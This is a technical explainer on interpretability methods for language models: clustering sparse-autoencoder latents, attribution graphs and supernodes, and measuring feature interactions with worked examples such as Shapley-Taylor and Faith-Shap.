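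Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a much narrower window, counting two latents as co-active only if they fired on the same token. They studied Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2 small, linked latents by Jaccard similarity, and raised the cutoff until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone. One of the remaining groups again represented the days of the week, this time in the first layer of GPT-2 small. It had seven latents for the days and an eighth connected to all of them. On its own, the eighth looked like a second "Tuesday" latent, but when it fired with a day's latent, it marked tokens with no space before the word. The examples that activate it most strongly would not have revealed this.

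A group of latents in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of", and both fire on "most of". The "some of" latent is stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of", so their relative strengths follow the amount. Clarke and colleagues describe this as composition.

Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, one latent fires on "how" in questions and another on "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both are partly active in phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. The same statistic can therefore mean that two features jointly describe an amount, or that the model has not resolved which of two readings applies. Clarke and colleagues distinguished these cases by reading examples, without intervening on the latents.

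The composition may also reflect the SAE more than the model. An SAE for the same layer with about 22 active latents per token, instead of 80, had a similar group with more distinct categories. In another group, only five latents track a character's position in web addresses about ten characters long. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE might give each position its own latent, which would remove the apparent combination.

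### Separating the model from the text

Many latents fire together because what they respond to occurs together in the text, as the words "Nobel" and "Peace" often do. A latent for curly brackets and one for variable names will fire in the same 256-token blocks because both occur in code. Several controls can narrow down why latents fire together, and each rules out a different explanation.

The simplest control accounts for how often each latent fires. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and are independent, they should fire together on 0.01%, or once in 10,000 tokens, far less than the 50 times in the example above. Clarke and colleagues compared observed rates with this expectation and found a wider spread than chance would produce. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and a few more often. Even when a pair fires together more often than expected, the cause may be the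 text rather than the model, since words in real documents aren't independent either.

Li and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the match between clusters based on firing and clusters based on direction. The real match was 954 standard deviations above the match obtained by randomly reassigning the direction-based cluster labels, and 74 above the match obtained by replacing the decoder vectors with random ones. An accidental match is therefore very unlikely, but both controls leave the documents unchanged, so topic could still explain why the latents fire together.

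To control for topic, a researcher could shuffle one latent's firings among the tokens of each document. This preserves how often the latent fires in each document but breaks its connection to particular tokens. If two latents coincide no more often in the original data than after shuffling, sharing a document is enough to explain their co-activation. The researcher could also write text that breaks the usual pairing, such as "Peace" without "Nobel" before it. If the latents then stop firing together, their co-activation probably reflected which words usually appear together in text.

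Even if co-activation survives all of these controls, it still takes an intervention to show that the model uses the group.

### How splitting and absorption distort groups

Real SAEs also split features as in the phi example. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to identify and a probe using both can recover "starts with L".

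Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b, one latent fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder vector includes some of the "starts with S" direction. This vector is about a fifth as similar to that direction as the main latent's is, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model still represented "starts with S" for this word, but the SAE had included it in the "short" latent.

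This happens because the SAE is trained to be sparse. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so an accurate description would need two active latents, one for "short" and a general one for "starts with S". The SAE gets the same reconstruction with only one active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switching off the general one.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic features at right angles to each other. A general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. In 10,000 inputs, the general feature would be active 2,500 times and the specific one 500 times, for a phi of about 0.40. After absorption, the general latent fires only on the 2,000 inputs where the general feature is active without the specific one, so the two latents never fire together and phi falls to about −0.11.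 The specific latent's decoder vector points along the sum of the two feature directions, which raises its cosine similarity with the general latent's from 0 to 0.71. Clustering by decoder direction would therefore group two latents that clustering by co-activation would separate.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Absorption would lower co-activation even though the features still occur together in the model. This complicates a result from Clarke and colleagues, who found that latents fire together less often as SAEs get wider and took this as a sign that the latents become more independent.

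Using fewer latents doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Broken Latents* describes a toy SAE with a single latent, trained on a general feature, two specific cases of it and an unrelated feature. The latent mixed the general feature with both specific ones. Having too many latents also caused errors. An SAE with eight latents for four independent features learned an extra latent for a combination of two of them. Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same directions prevented these errors, but only when there were at least as many latents as features.

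Other SAEs are designed to capture the hierarchy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents an SAE that picks one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution, and chooses the next to explain what remains. On synthetic features arranged in a tree, it preserved the relations within and between levels better than standard SAEs did. It is not yet clear which design best matches a given model's own features, so it makes sense to repeat the clustering with SAEs of several widths and sparsities and see which groups recur.

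### Groups of neurons

Another option is to skip the SAE and group the neurons of an MLP layer directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the layer's neuron activations on many tokens as a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

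A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z gives every neuron's weight in one group, and Y gives the strength of each group on each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so groups can only be added together, although individual weights in Z can be negative. The algorithm starts with random values and alternates between improving Z and improving Y. It keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, so that each group involves few neurons. Multiplying a column of Z by the MLP layer's output matrix gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream. A language model then names the group from the tokens where its entries in Y are largest or, for later layers, from the output words that the direction promotes or suppresses.

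Shafran and colleagues tested 100 such groups per layer by adding each group's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They tried seven strengths, each positive and negative, and generated eight continuations per setting. A language model rated how fluent the continuations were and how well they expressed the group's concept, and each group was scored at its best setting. The neuron groups did better than latents from public SAEs and latents from an SAE with the same number of latents trained on the same data. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a known concept.

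Training an SAE on the same data makes the comparison fairer, because more data or more latents can't explain the difference. But Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 groups at a time, far fewer than the latents in a typical public SAE, and left open whether the method works with thousands. The steering results also don't show that the model combines the groups by addition. Addition is built into the product ZY, just as it is into an SAE's decoder.

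Their weekday experiment bears more directly on how features combine. In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days shared some neurons and also had neurons of their own. Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven days' scores by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. Shafran and colleagues describe the model as adding together a general "weekday" part and a day-specific part, but they amplified the two only separately, so the experiment can't rule out an interaction.

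### Feature families in search embeddings

Groups can also be hierarchical. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. An OpenAI embedding model turned each abstract into a single vector, as a bi-encoder does, so two latents are co-active here if they fire on the same abstract.

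O'Neill and colleagues keep only latents whose automatically written descriptions accurately predict when they fire. For each pair, they divide the number of abstracts on which both latents fire by the number on which the first one fires. If a "galaxies" latent fires on 1,000 abstracts and a "spiral galaxies" latent fires on 100 of those and no others, the result is 0.1 with "galaxies" first and 1 with "spiral galaxies" first. They use these values as the strengths of links between latents and remove links below 0.1. They then keep the strongest set of links that connects the latents without forming loops, and point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. A family consists of a starting latent, called the parent, and every latent that can be reached from it by following the links. Finally, they remove the parents, repeat the procedure to find smaller families, and discard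 near-duplicates.

To score a family, a language model writes one description for the whole group and uses it to predict which abstracts activate its members. The median F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.80 and 0.86 for astronomy and between 0.73 and 0.80 for computer science. A second score is the ratio of how often children fire with their parent to how often they fire with one another, which should be high in a clear hierarchy. The median ratio was between 6.9 and 11.8 for astronomy and between 1.2 and 3.5 for computer science, so the computer science hierarchy was much weaker.

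The procedure would produce a tree even if the concepts had no hierarchy, because it rules out loops and uses frequency alone to decide which latent is the parent. In a different setting, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) orders 269,580 latents from 36 SAEs by placing one latent under another if it fires only where the other does. Of the latents placed under another, 87% were under a very broad one, and most of these pairs were not a general concept and a special case of it. O'Neill and colleagues' scores for descriptions and co-activation are therefore more informative than the tree.

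They also used the latents to steer search. For 50 queries in each field, they set one of the query's active latents to zero, raised an unrelated one, and retrieved the ten closest papers again. A language model then compared the old and new results and guessed from five options which concepts had gained or lost weight. For modified queries with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the guesses were about 20% more accurate than when another language model rewrote the query in words instead. Steering whole families was about as accurate as steering single latents, but it beat rewriting only when it reduced a family's weight.

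This experiment can't reveal an interaction between features. Changing a latent by δ adds δd to the query vector, where d is the latent's decoder direction, and changes the dot product with each document by δ(d · document). If two latents change, their effects add. Cosine similarity also divides by the query vector's length, but that length is the same for every document, so the ranking doesn't change. Any interaction would have to occur earlier, while the embedding model is processing the text.

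The test also doesn't measure how much ranking accuracy the latents preserve. A correct guess about which concept gained weight shows that the results moved in the intended direction, but the retrieved papers could still be less relevant to the query. O'Neill and colleagues left it to later work to compare the reconstructed and original embeddings on MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings.

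## Grouping features by their role in a traced computation

An attribution graph shows how features affect the model's output, one prompt at a time, which clustering features by direction or by when they fire does not. Most of its nodes are features active on the prompt, and its edges measure how much each feature adds to later features and to the output. Researchers can then group features by what activates them and what they affect.

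The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the same output, so only the intermediate steps can show which one the model took.

### Building the graph

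In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substitute these predictions for the MLP layers to build a replacement model. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

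Because that is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the sizes it divides by during normalisation.
2. Fix both at their recorded values in the replacement model.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

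The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Fixing the attention weights is the same step that made Elhage and colleagues' attention-only models linear. The only nonlinearity left is in the latents themselves, each of which stays at zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The input to a latent t is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of node s is the weight of the edge between them:

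A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the most likely outputs, and the differences added in step 3, which are called error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the replacement model gives no way to trace where they come from.

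Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, the totals for all pairs of nodes are

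A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the most influential nodes and edges typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

### Why researchers merge nodes by hand

Hundreds of nodes often remain after pruning, partly because transcoders split features as SAEs do. When a model completes an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three latents feed the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. Transcoders trained separately for each layer add more duplicates. One graph built from them had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row.

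Researchers merge nodes in an attribution graph into supernodes and treat each supernode as one step in the computation. Ameisen and colleagues grouped latents that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar outputs or had similar edges, depending on the mechanism they wanted to describe. They generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried clustering by decoder direction and by the graph's edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed.

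*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the result for a version of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. The model also uses paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, open-source software that finds and displays such graphs, but users still have to create the supernodes themselves. Fully annotating one graph can take an hour or two.

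### Clustering by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the merging by comparing what drives each feature and what it does to the output. They apply the method to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder latents. As in the graphs above, they treat the nonlinear steps as fixed for each prompt. A neuron's attribution profile then consists of two lists:

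input attribution from token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂logit_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation and x_i is the vector for token i. Multiplying a value by a gradient estimates how much that value contributes. On the Dallas prompt, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and raise the scores of "Austin" and "Texas". The clustering works as follows:

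1. Trace a graph for every prompt in a dataset, and keep the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the summed scores of the five likeliest outputs.
2. For every pair of neurons, take each prompt on which both remain. Compute the cosine similarity u of their input attributions and v of their output contributions.
3. Set negative similarities to zero and take the harmonic mean, 2uv / (u + v), which is zero if either one is.
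4. Average the results over those prompts.
5. Apply spectral clustering, with the number of clusters chosen by hand.

The harmonic mean keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects. If u is 1 and v is −0.2, the ordinary mean is 0.4 and the harmonic mean is 0. With 64 clusters on a set of capital-city questions, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the candidate outputs, compared with 10.3% of pairs when Arora and colleagues joined the two lists and applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The clusters were not sharply separated, however. Their silhouette score, which compares similarity within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.19.

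Two language models are used to label each cluster. The first is given the cluster's average profile and proposes descriptions. The second is given only a description and the prompts, and predicts the profile. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, and the highest-scoring description becomes the label. Inputs and outputs get separate descriptions. On eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas prompt, the language model's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the language model's scored 0.81 and the expert's scored 0.65. The language model had an advantage because its score was for the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same predictor that produced the scores.

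Arora and colleagues then set each cluster's neurons to zero. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. Both changes fit the labels. But "Dallas Texas" covers both the city and the state, which the hand-made groups kept separate, so the ablation doesn't isolate the intermediate step.

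### Having a language model sort the features

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, uses a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature based on five passages that activate it and the output words it most promotes and suppresses. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant. It assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, and a final pass merges equivalent groups and drops unhelpful ones. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about five cents.

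The pipeline was tested on Gemma-2-2B with 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. It produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a feature for the state or country, but the pipeline didn't group it. In the third, the graph contained no such feature.

GPT-5 mini receives the prompt, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so it might be biased toward producing a "Texas" group. The instruction to take names from the feature descriptions rather than the prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The interventions are better evidence, because setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its activation raised it.

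The pipeline groups features by their descriptions. The graph determines which features the pipeline considers and in what order, but the pipeline ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and token position.

### Grouping by responses to varied prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, observe the same features on several related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short variations, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". For each feature, Birardi and Paulo record which words it is most active on, how consistent they are, and how widely its activity spreads. Fixed rules then assign it a role:

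- It detects a word if it peaks on the same content word each time.
- It represents a concept if its peaks cover several related content words.
- It represents a relationship or context if its activity is spread over much of the text.
- It promotes a word ("say X") if it is in layer 7 or later and peaks on words such as "is" or "the" near that word.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, this placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

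Birardi and Paulo use two scores to measure how much of the graph the grouped features cover. Completeness measures how much of the input to each remaining node comes from grouped features, giving more weight to influential nodes. Replacement measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens through grouped features. For example, a chain might run from one token through two features to an output, with each node after the token getting 80% of its input from the previous node and the rest from unexplained sources. Completeness would be 0.8, but replacement would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the 80% share is multiplied over three steps.

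The first version of the paper, from November 2025, reported a mean completeness of 0.83 and a mean replacement of 0.54 over five prompts. In the 2026 version, the Dallas graph scores 0.83 and 0.53, while a human-made grouping of the same graph scores 0.70 and 0.30. But the human grouping contains only 21 features, and keeping more features tends to raise both scores.

The first version also compared probe prompting with geometric clustering, which groups features by the distances between them, but only on one circuit. Neither score could distinguish the two groupings, because the scores depend on which features a method keeps and not on how it groups them. They measure coverage, so a high score is not evidence that the groups are right. The 2026 version has no such comparison because Birardi and Paulo found no standard clustering method to compare with.

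### What counts as the same role

| Method | Two features belong together if they | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by hand | share whatever matters for the mechanism under study | one prompt's graph, plus text that activates the features |
| ADAG | get their activation from the same tokens and push the same outputs | gradients on a set of prompts |
| Patel and colleagues' pipeline | have descriptions that name the same concept and the same kind of effect | text that activates the features, and the words they promote |
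| Probe prompting | peak on the same words, or promote the same word | activations on the prompt and its variations |

Two features can concern the same concept and still have different roles. Birardi and Paulo conclude that one latent in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B promotes "capital" as the next word, and they label it "say capital". On the Dallas prompt it peaks on "is", which alone would suggest a detector for that word, but on variations of the prompt it also peaks on "the" and "as", and it is strongest just before "capital". Other latents respond to the word "capital" itself and represent part of the question. Clustering by meaning alone could merge them with the "say capital" latent, even though that latent affects what the model writes next.

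Patel and colleagues' instructions forbid merging "X" with "say X" or "suppress X". ADAG needs no such rule, since differences in output contributions already lower the similarity. One of its clusters, "not[southern capitals]", consists of neurons that suppress answers such as "Austin". Ablating it raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. If a researcher combined these neurons with others that promote southern capitals, steering the whole group could have little effect, because their effects would partly cancel.

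### Limits of groups taken from graphs

An edge's weight is specific to one prompt, because it depends on the activations and attention weights recorded on that prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. ADAG reduces this dependence on a single prompt by averaging similarities over many prompts. Probe prompting tests how features respond to related prompts, but the edges still come from the original prompt. Patel and colleagues use 100 prompts but group the features of each graph separately. None of the graphs explain why attention heads attend where they do.

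Reconstruction error is a separate problem. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of about 22%. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not find out what had led to the refusal. Probe prompting's scores penalise a grouping for unexplained input but can't recover what is missing. ADAG avoids the problem by using the model's own neurons, but neurons are harder to interpret. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on neurons, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder latents, and for a question about Burlington it no longer found a "Vermont" group.

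Even an accurate transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the adjusted replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. For addition, other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers on a helix, whereas attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because their training rewards preserving information but not shape.

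A readable label is also weak evidence that a group is a unit of the computation. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found that language models add using one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most had names such as "digit tokens" or "plus signs". Yet on 20 of the graphs traced from these problems, a language model given a group's description could pick out a member of the group from ten features 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This score shows that the members of a group resemble one another, but features can do so without forming a step in the addition.

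Labels can also be wrong. Working only from text examples, Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the incorrect one fits 31 + 54.

All three automated methods therefore need interventions to support their labels. Patel and colleagues intervened only on the intermediate groups. Birardi and Paulo swapped the features of one entity for those of another, which redirected the answer much more often than swapping matched random features did. Arora and colleagues ablated 25 clusters on the Dallas prompt, and 21 of these ablations left the probability of "Austin" between 94% and 97%. Those 21 included clusters with readable labels, such as "Las Vegas Nevada" and "Hawaii Hilo".

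Finally, the edges can't show whether two features interact, because their contributions to a later feature's input always add. Whether they interact depends on the later feature's threshold, much as it depends on a neuron's constant offset in an MLP layer. Suppose "Texas" and "capital" each add 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. They interact if its threshold is 4 but not if it is 1, and the edges are the same in both cases.

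## Measuring whether two features interact

To find out whether two features such as "Texas" and "capital" interact, a researcher needs four measurements of some output f, one for each combination of the two:

interaction = f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

Regrouping the same terms gives [f(both) − f(b only)] − [f(a only) − f(neither)], the effect of a when b is present minus its effect when b is absent. Swapping a and b leaves the value unchanged, so the formula doesn't single out either feature as the modifier.

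### AND, OR and redundancy

Let a and b be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Three simple functions give three different results:

| Features present | Adding: a + b | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | OR: min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The sign alone does not identify the mechanism. For example, if b blocks a, so that the output is 1 with a alone and 0 in the other three cases, the interaction is again −1, even though the features are not redundant. Reporting all four scores is therefore worthwhile.

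In the OR case, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. Backup components produce a milder version of this pattern. For example, suppose a main component contributes 1, and a backup contributes 0.7 only when the main component is missing. The output is 1 with both, 1 with only the main component, 0.7 with only the backup, and 0 with neither, so the interaction is −0.7. Ablating the main component alone lowers the output by only 0.3, and ablating the backup alone doesn't change it.

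If the clean and corrupted runs differ only in these two features, the interaction equals the effect of noising one feature (removing it when both are present) minus the effect of denoising it (restoring it when both are missing). Only noising detects both features of an AND, as in the Nobel example, and only denoising detects both features of an OR.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this contrast to sort the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. In one task, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from components with the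 same function, as one would expect of backups. AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but the sorting almost guarantees this because noising had not picked out those connections. The variation between random seeds is more informative. Circuits found by noising alone varied more than circuits found with both methods, as expected if noising keeps an arbitrary member of each redundant set. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some additive connections are labelled AND. The proportions of the three types also differed between search algorithms, so they don't measure how redundant GPT-2 small is.

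### The scale of the output

Suppose the probability of a word is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.2 with a only, 0.4 with b only and 0.8 with both. Whether a and b interact depends on the scale:

| Scale | Effect of a without b | Effect of a with b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Log odds | 0.81 | 1.79 | 0.98 |

Suppose feature a raises the probability of an output from 0.1 to 0.2 when feature b is absent, and from 0.4 to 0.8 when b is present. It doubles the probability in both cases, which adds the same amount to the log probability, so the features don't interact on that scale. They do interact in log odds, because a multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by 2.25 without b and by 6 with b. The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the probability is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with either one alone and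 0.6 with both, the interaction is +0.1 in probability but −0.41 in log probability.

Some interactions have the same sign on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. If neither feature has an effect alone but the two together raise the output, three of the four scores are equal and the fourth is higher, so the interaction is positive on every such scale. By the same argument, a pure OR is negative on all of these scales. The sign can depend on the scale in the cases between these two, where each feature has some effect alone.

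Logits are usually the sensible output to use when measuring interactions in a language model, because the step from the final activation to the logits is additive apart from normalisation. The difference between two words' logits also equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the other words in the vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues instead used KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. For small changes in the logits, it grows roughly with the square of the change. Removing two components with equal, additive effects on the logits can therefore raise it about four times as much as removing one, which would look like a positive interaction.

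### What counts as absent

The formula also requires choosing what value a feature takes when it is absent. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replaced missing words with a vector of zeros in one model and missing numerical features with their training average in another. This choice determines the result for the AND function, ReLU(a + b − 1). If absent features are set to 0, the interaction is +1. If each feature is present half the time and absent features are set to their average of 0.5, the score is 0 with both absent, 0.5 with either one present and 1 with both present, so the interaction is 0. It disappears because the comparison now covers only the region where the function is linear.

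When f is smooth, the interaction is the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b integrated over the rectangle of values between absent and present. This derivative measures how fast the slope in a changes as b increases. For f = 3ab it is 3 everywhere, so raising both features from 0 to 1 gives an interaction of 3, while raising both from 0 to 0.5 gives only 0.75. Interactions of this kind shrink faster than separate effects as the intervention gets smaller, so a test with small changes can make a model look more additive than it is under full ablation.

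ReLU(a + b − 1) consists of two flat pieces that meet along the line a + b = 1. Its mixed derivative is zero on both pieces, so the whole interaction comes from the fold between them. Computing second derivatives at a single activation will miss this interaction, but the four measurements will detect it.

### Which directions count as features

Whether two features interact can depend on the directions used to describe the activation. For example, if an output equals xy, where x and y are an activation's coordinates along two directions, then features along those directions interact. Turning the two axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. Since xy = (u² − v²)/2, the output is a sum of one term in u and one in v, so features along the new directions don't interact.

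Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how much interactions matter for SAE latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token position and subtracted the contributions of random subsets from the activation. They kept everything else fixed, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, and ran the remaining layers. They then fitted a sum of separate effects, one per latent, to 256 of the subsets and tested it on 128 others. Across six behaviours and three models, the sum typically left 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation in the output unexplained.

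They then repeated the test with rotated directions that span the same space and have the same total. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the sum left more unexplained for the rotated directions than for the latents. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 12.0% for the rotated directions and 2.2% for the latents. For comparing numbers in the same model, however, the shares were 6.6% and 6.5%. SAE latents therefore seem better than arbitrary directions for describing effects that add, although the margin varies widely.

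The low percentages come from fairly late layers. On factual prompts in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 26.6% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. The rotated directions mostly showed a similar decline, which suggests that the share falls partly because fewer nonlinear steps remain. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions they removed, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine cases, as expected from the argument about small interventions.

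Steering Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 directions in different layers produced much larger interactions. A sum of the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation in multiple-choice accuracy unexplained, and adding a term for every pair of directions reduced this to 39%. But a question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit, so effects that add in the logits may still interact in the accuracy.

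### Summarising interactions among many features

Whether two features interact can depend on a third. In ReLU(a + b + c − 1), the interaction between a and b is +1 when c is absent and 0 when c is present, because the function then becomes a + b. An interaction index summarises such cases by assigning one value to each feature and one to each pair.

Dhamdhere and colleagues defined the Shapley-Taylor index. For pairs, it works as follows:

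1. A single feature's value is its effect when all the others are absent.
2. To score a pair, put all the features in a random order and make present only those that come before both members of the pair.
3. Measure the pair's interaction in that setting, and average over all orders.

In one study of a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, the interaction due to the negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in the score.

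Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose the values by fitting. For any subset of features, adding the values of the singles and pairs it contains should come as close as possible to the model's output for that subset. The fit has to be exact when no features or all features are present. Between those extremes, a subset of s out of d features gets a weight proportional to

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

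where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size.

Both indices can be worked out by hand for F = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 6x₁x₂x₃. The output is 0 with no features, 1 with any one, 2 with any two and 9 with all three.

Shapley-Taylor assigns each single feature a value of 1. Without feature 3, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With feature 3, it is 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6. Feature 3 comes before both of the others in a third of all orders, so the pair's value is 6/3 = 2. The other two pairs also have a value of 2, by symmetry.

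For Faith-Shap, let s be the value of each single feature and p the value of each pair. An exact fit for all three features requires 3s + 3p = 9, so p = 3 − s. The fitted output is then s for one feature and 2s + p = s + 3 for two. With three features in total, subsets of one and two have equal weight, so the error to minimise is

3(1 − s)² + 3(2 − (s + 3))² = 6 + 6s²

The minimum is at s = 0, which makes p = 3.

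| Features present | True output | Shapley-Taylor sum | Faith-Shap sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Shapley-Taylor matches the formula's single-feature effects but is off by 2 for every pair. Faith-Shap gives each feature 0, although each adds 1 on its own, and is off by 1 for every pair. Both indices give every pair a large value, although no two of these features interact unless the third is present. A large value for a pair may therefore come from a three-way interaction that the index has spread over its pairs.

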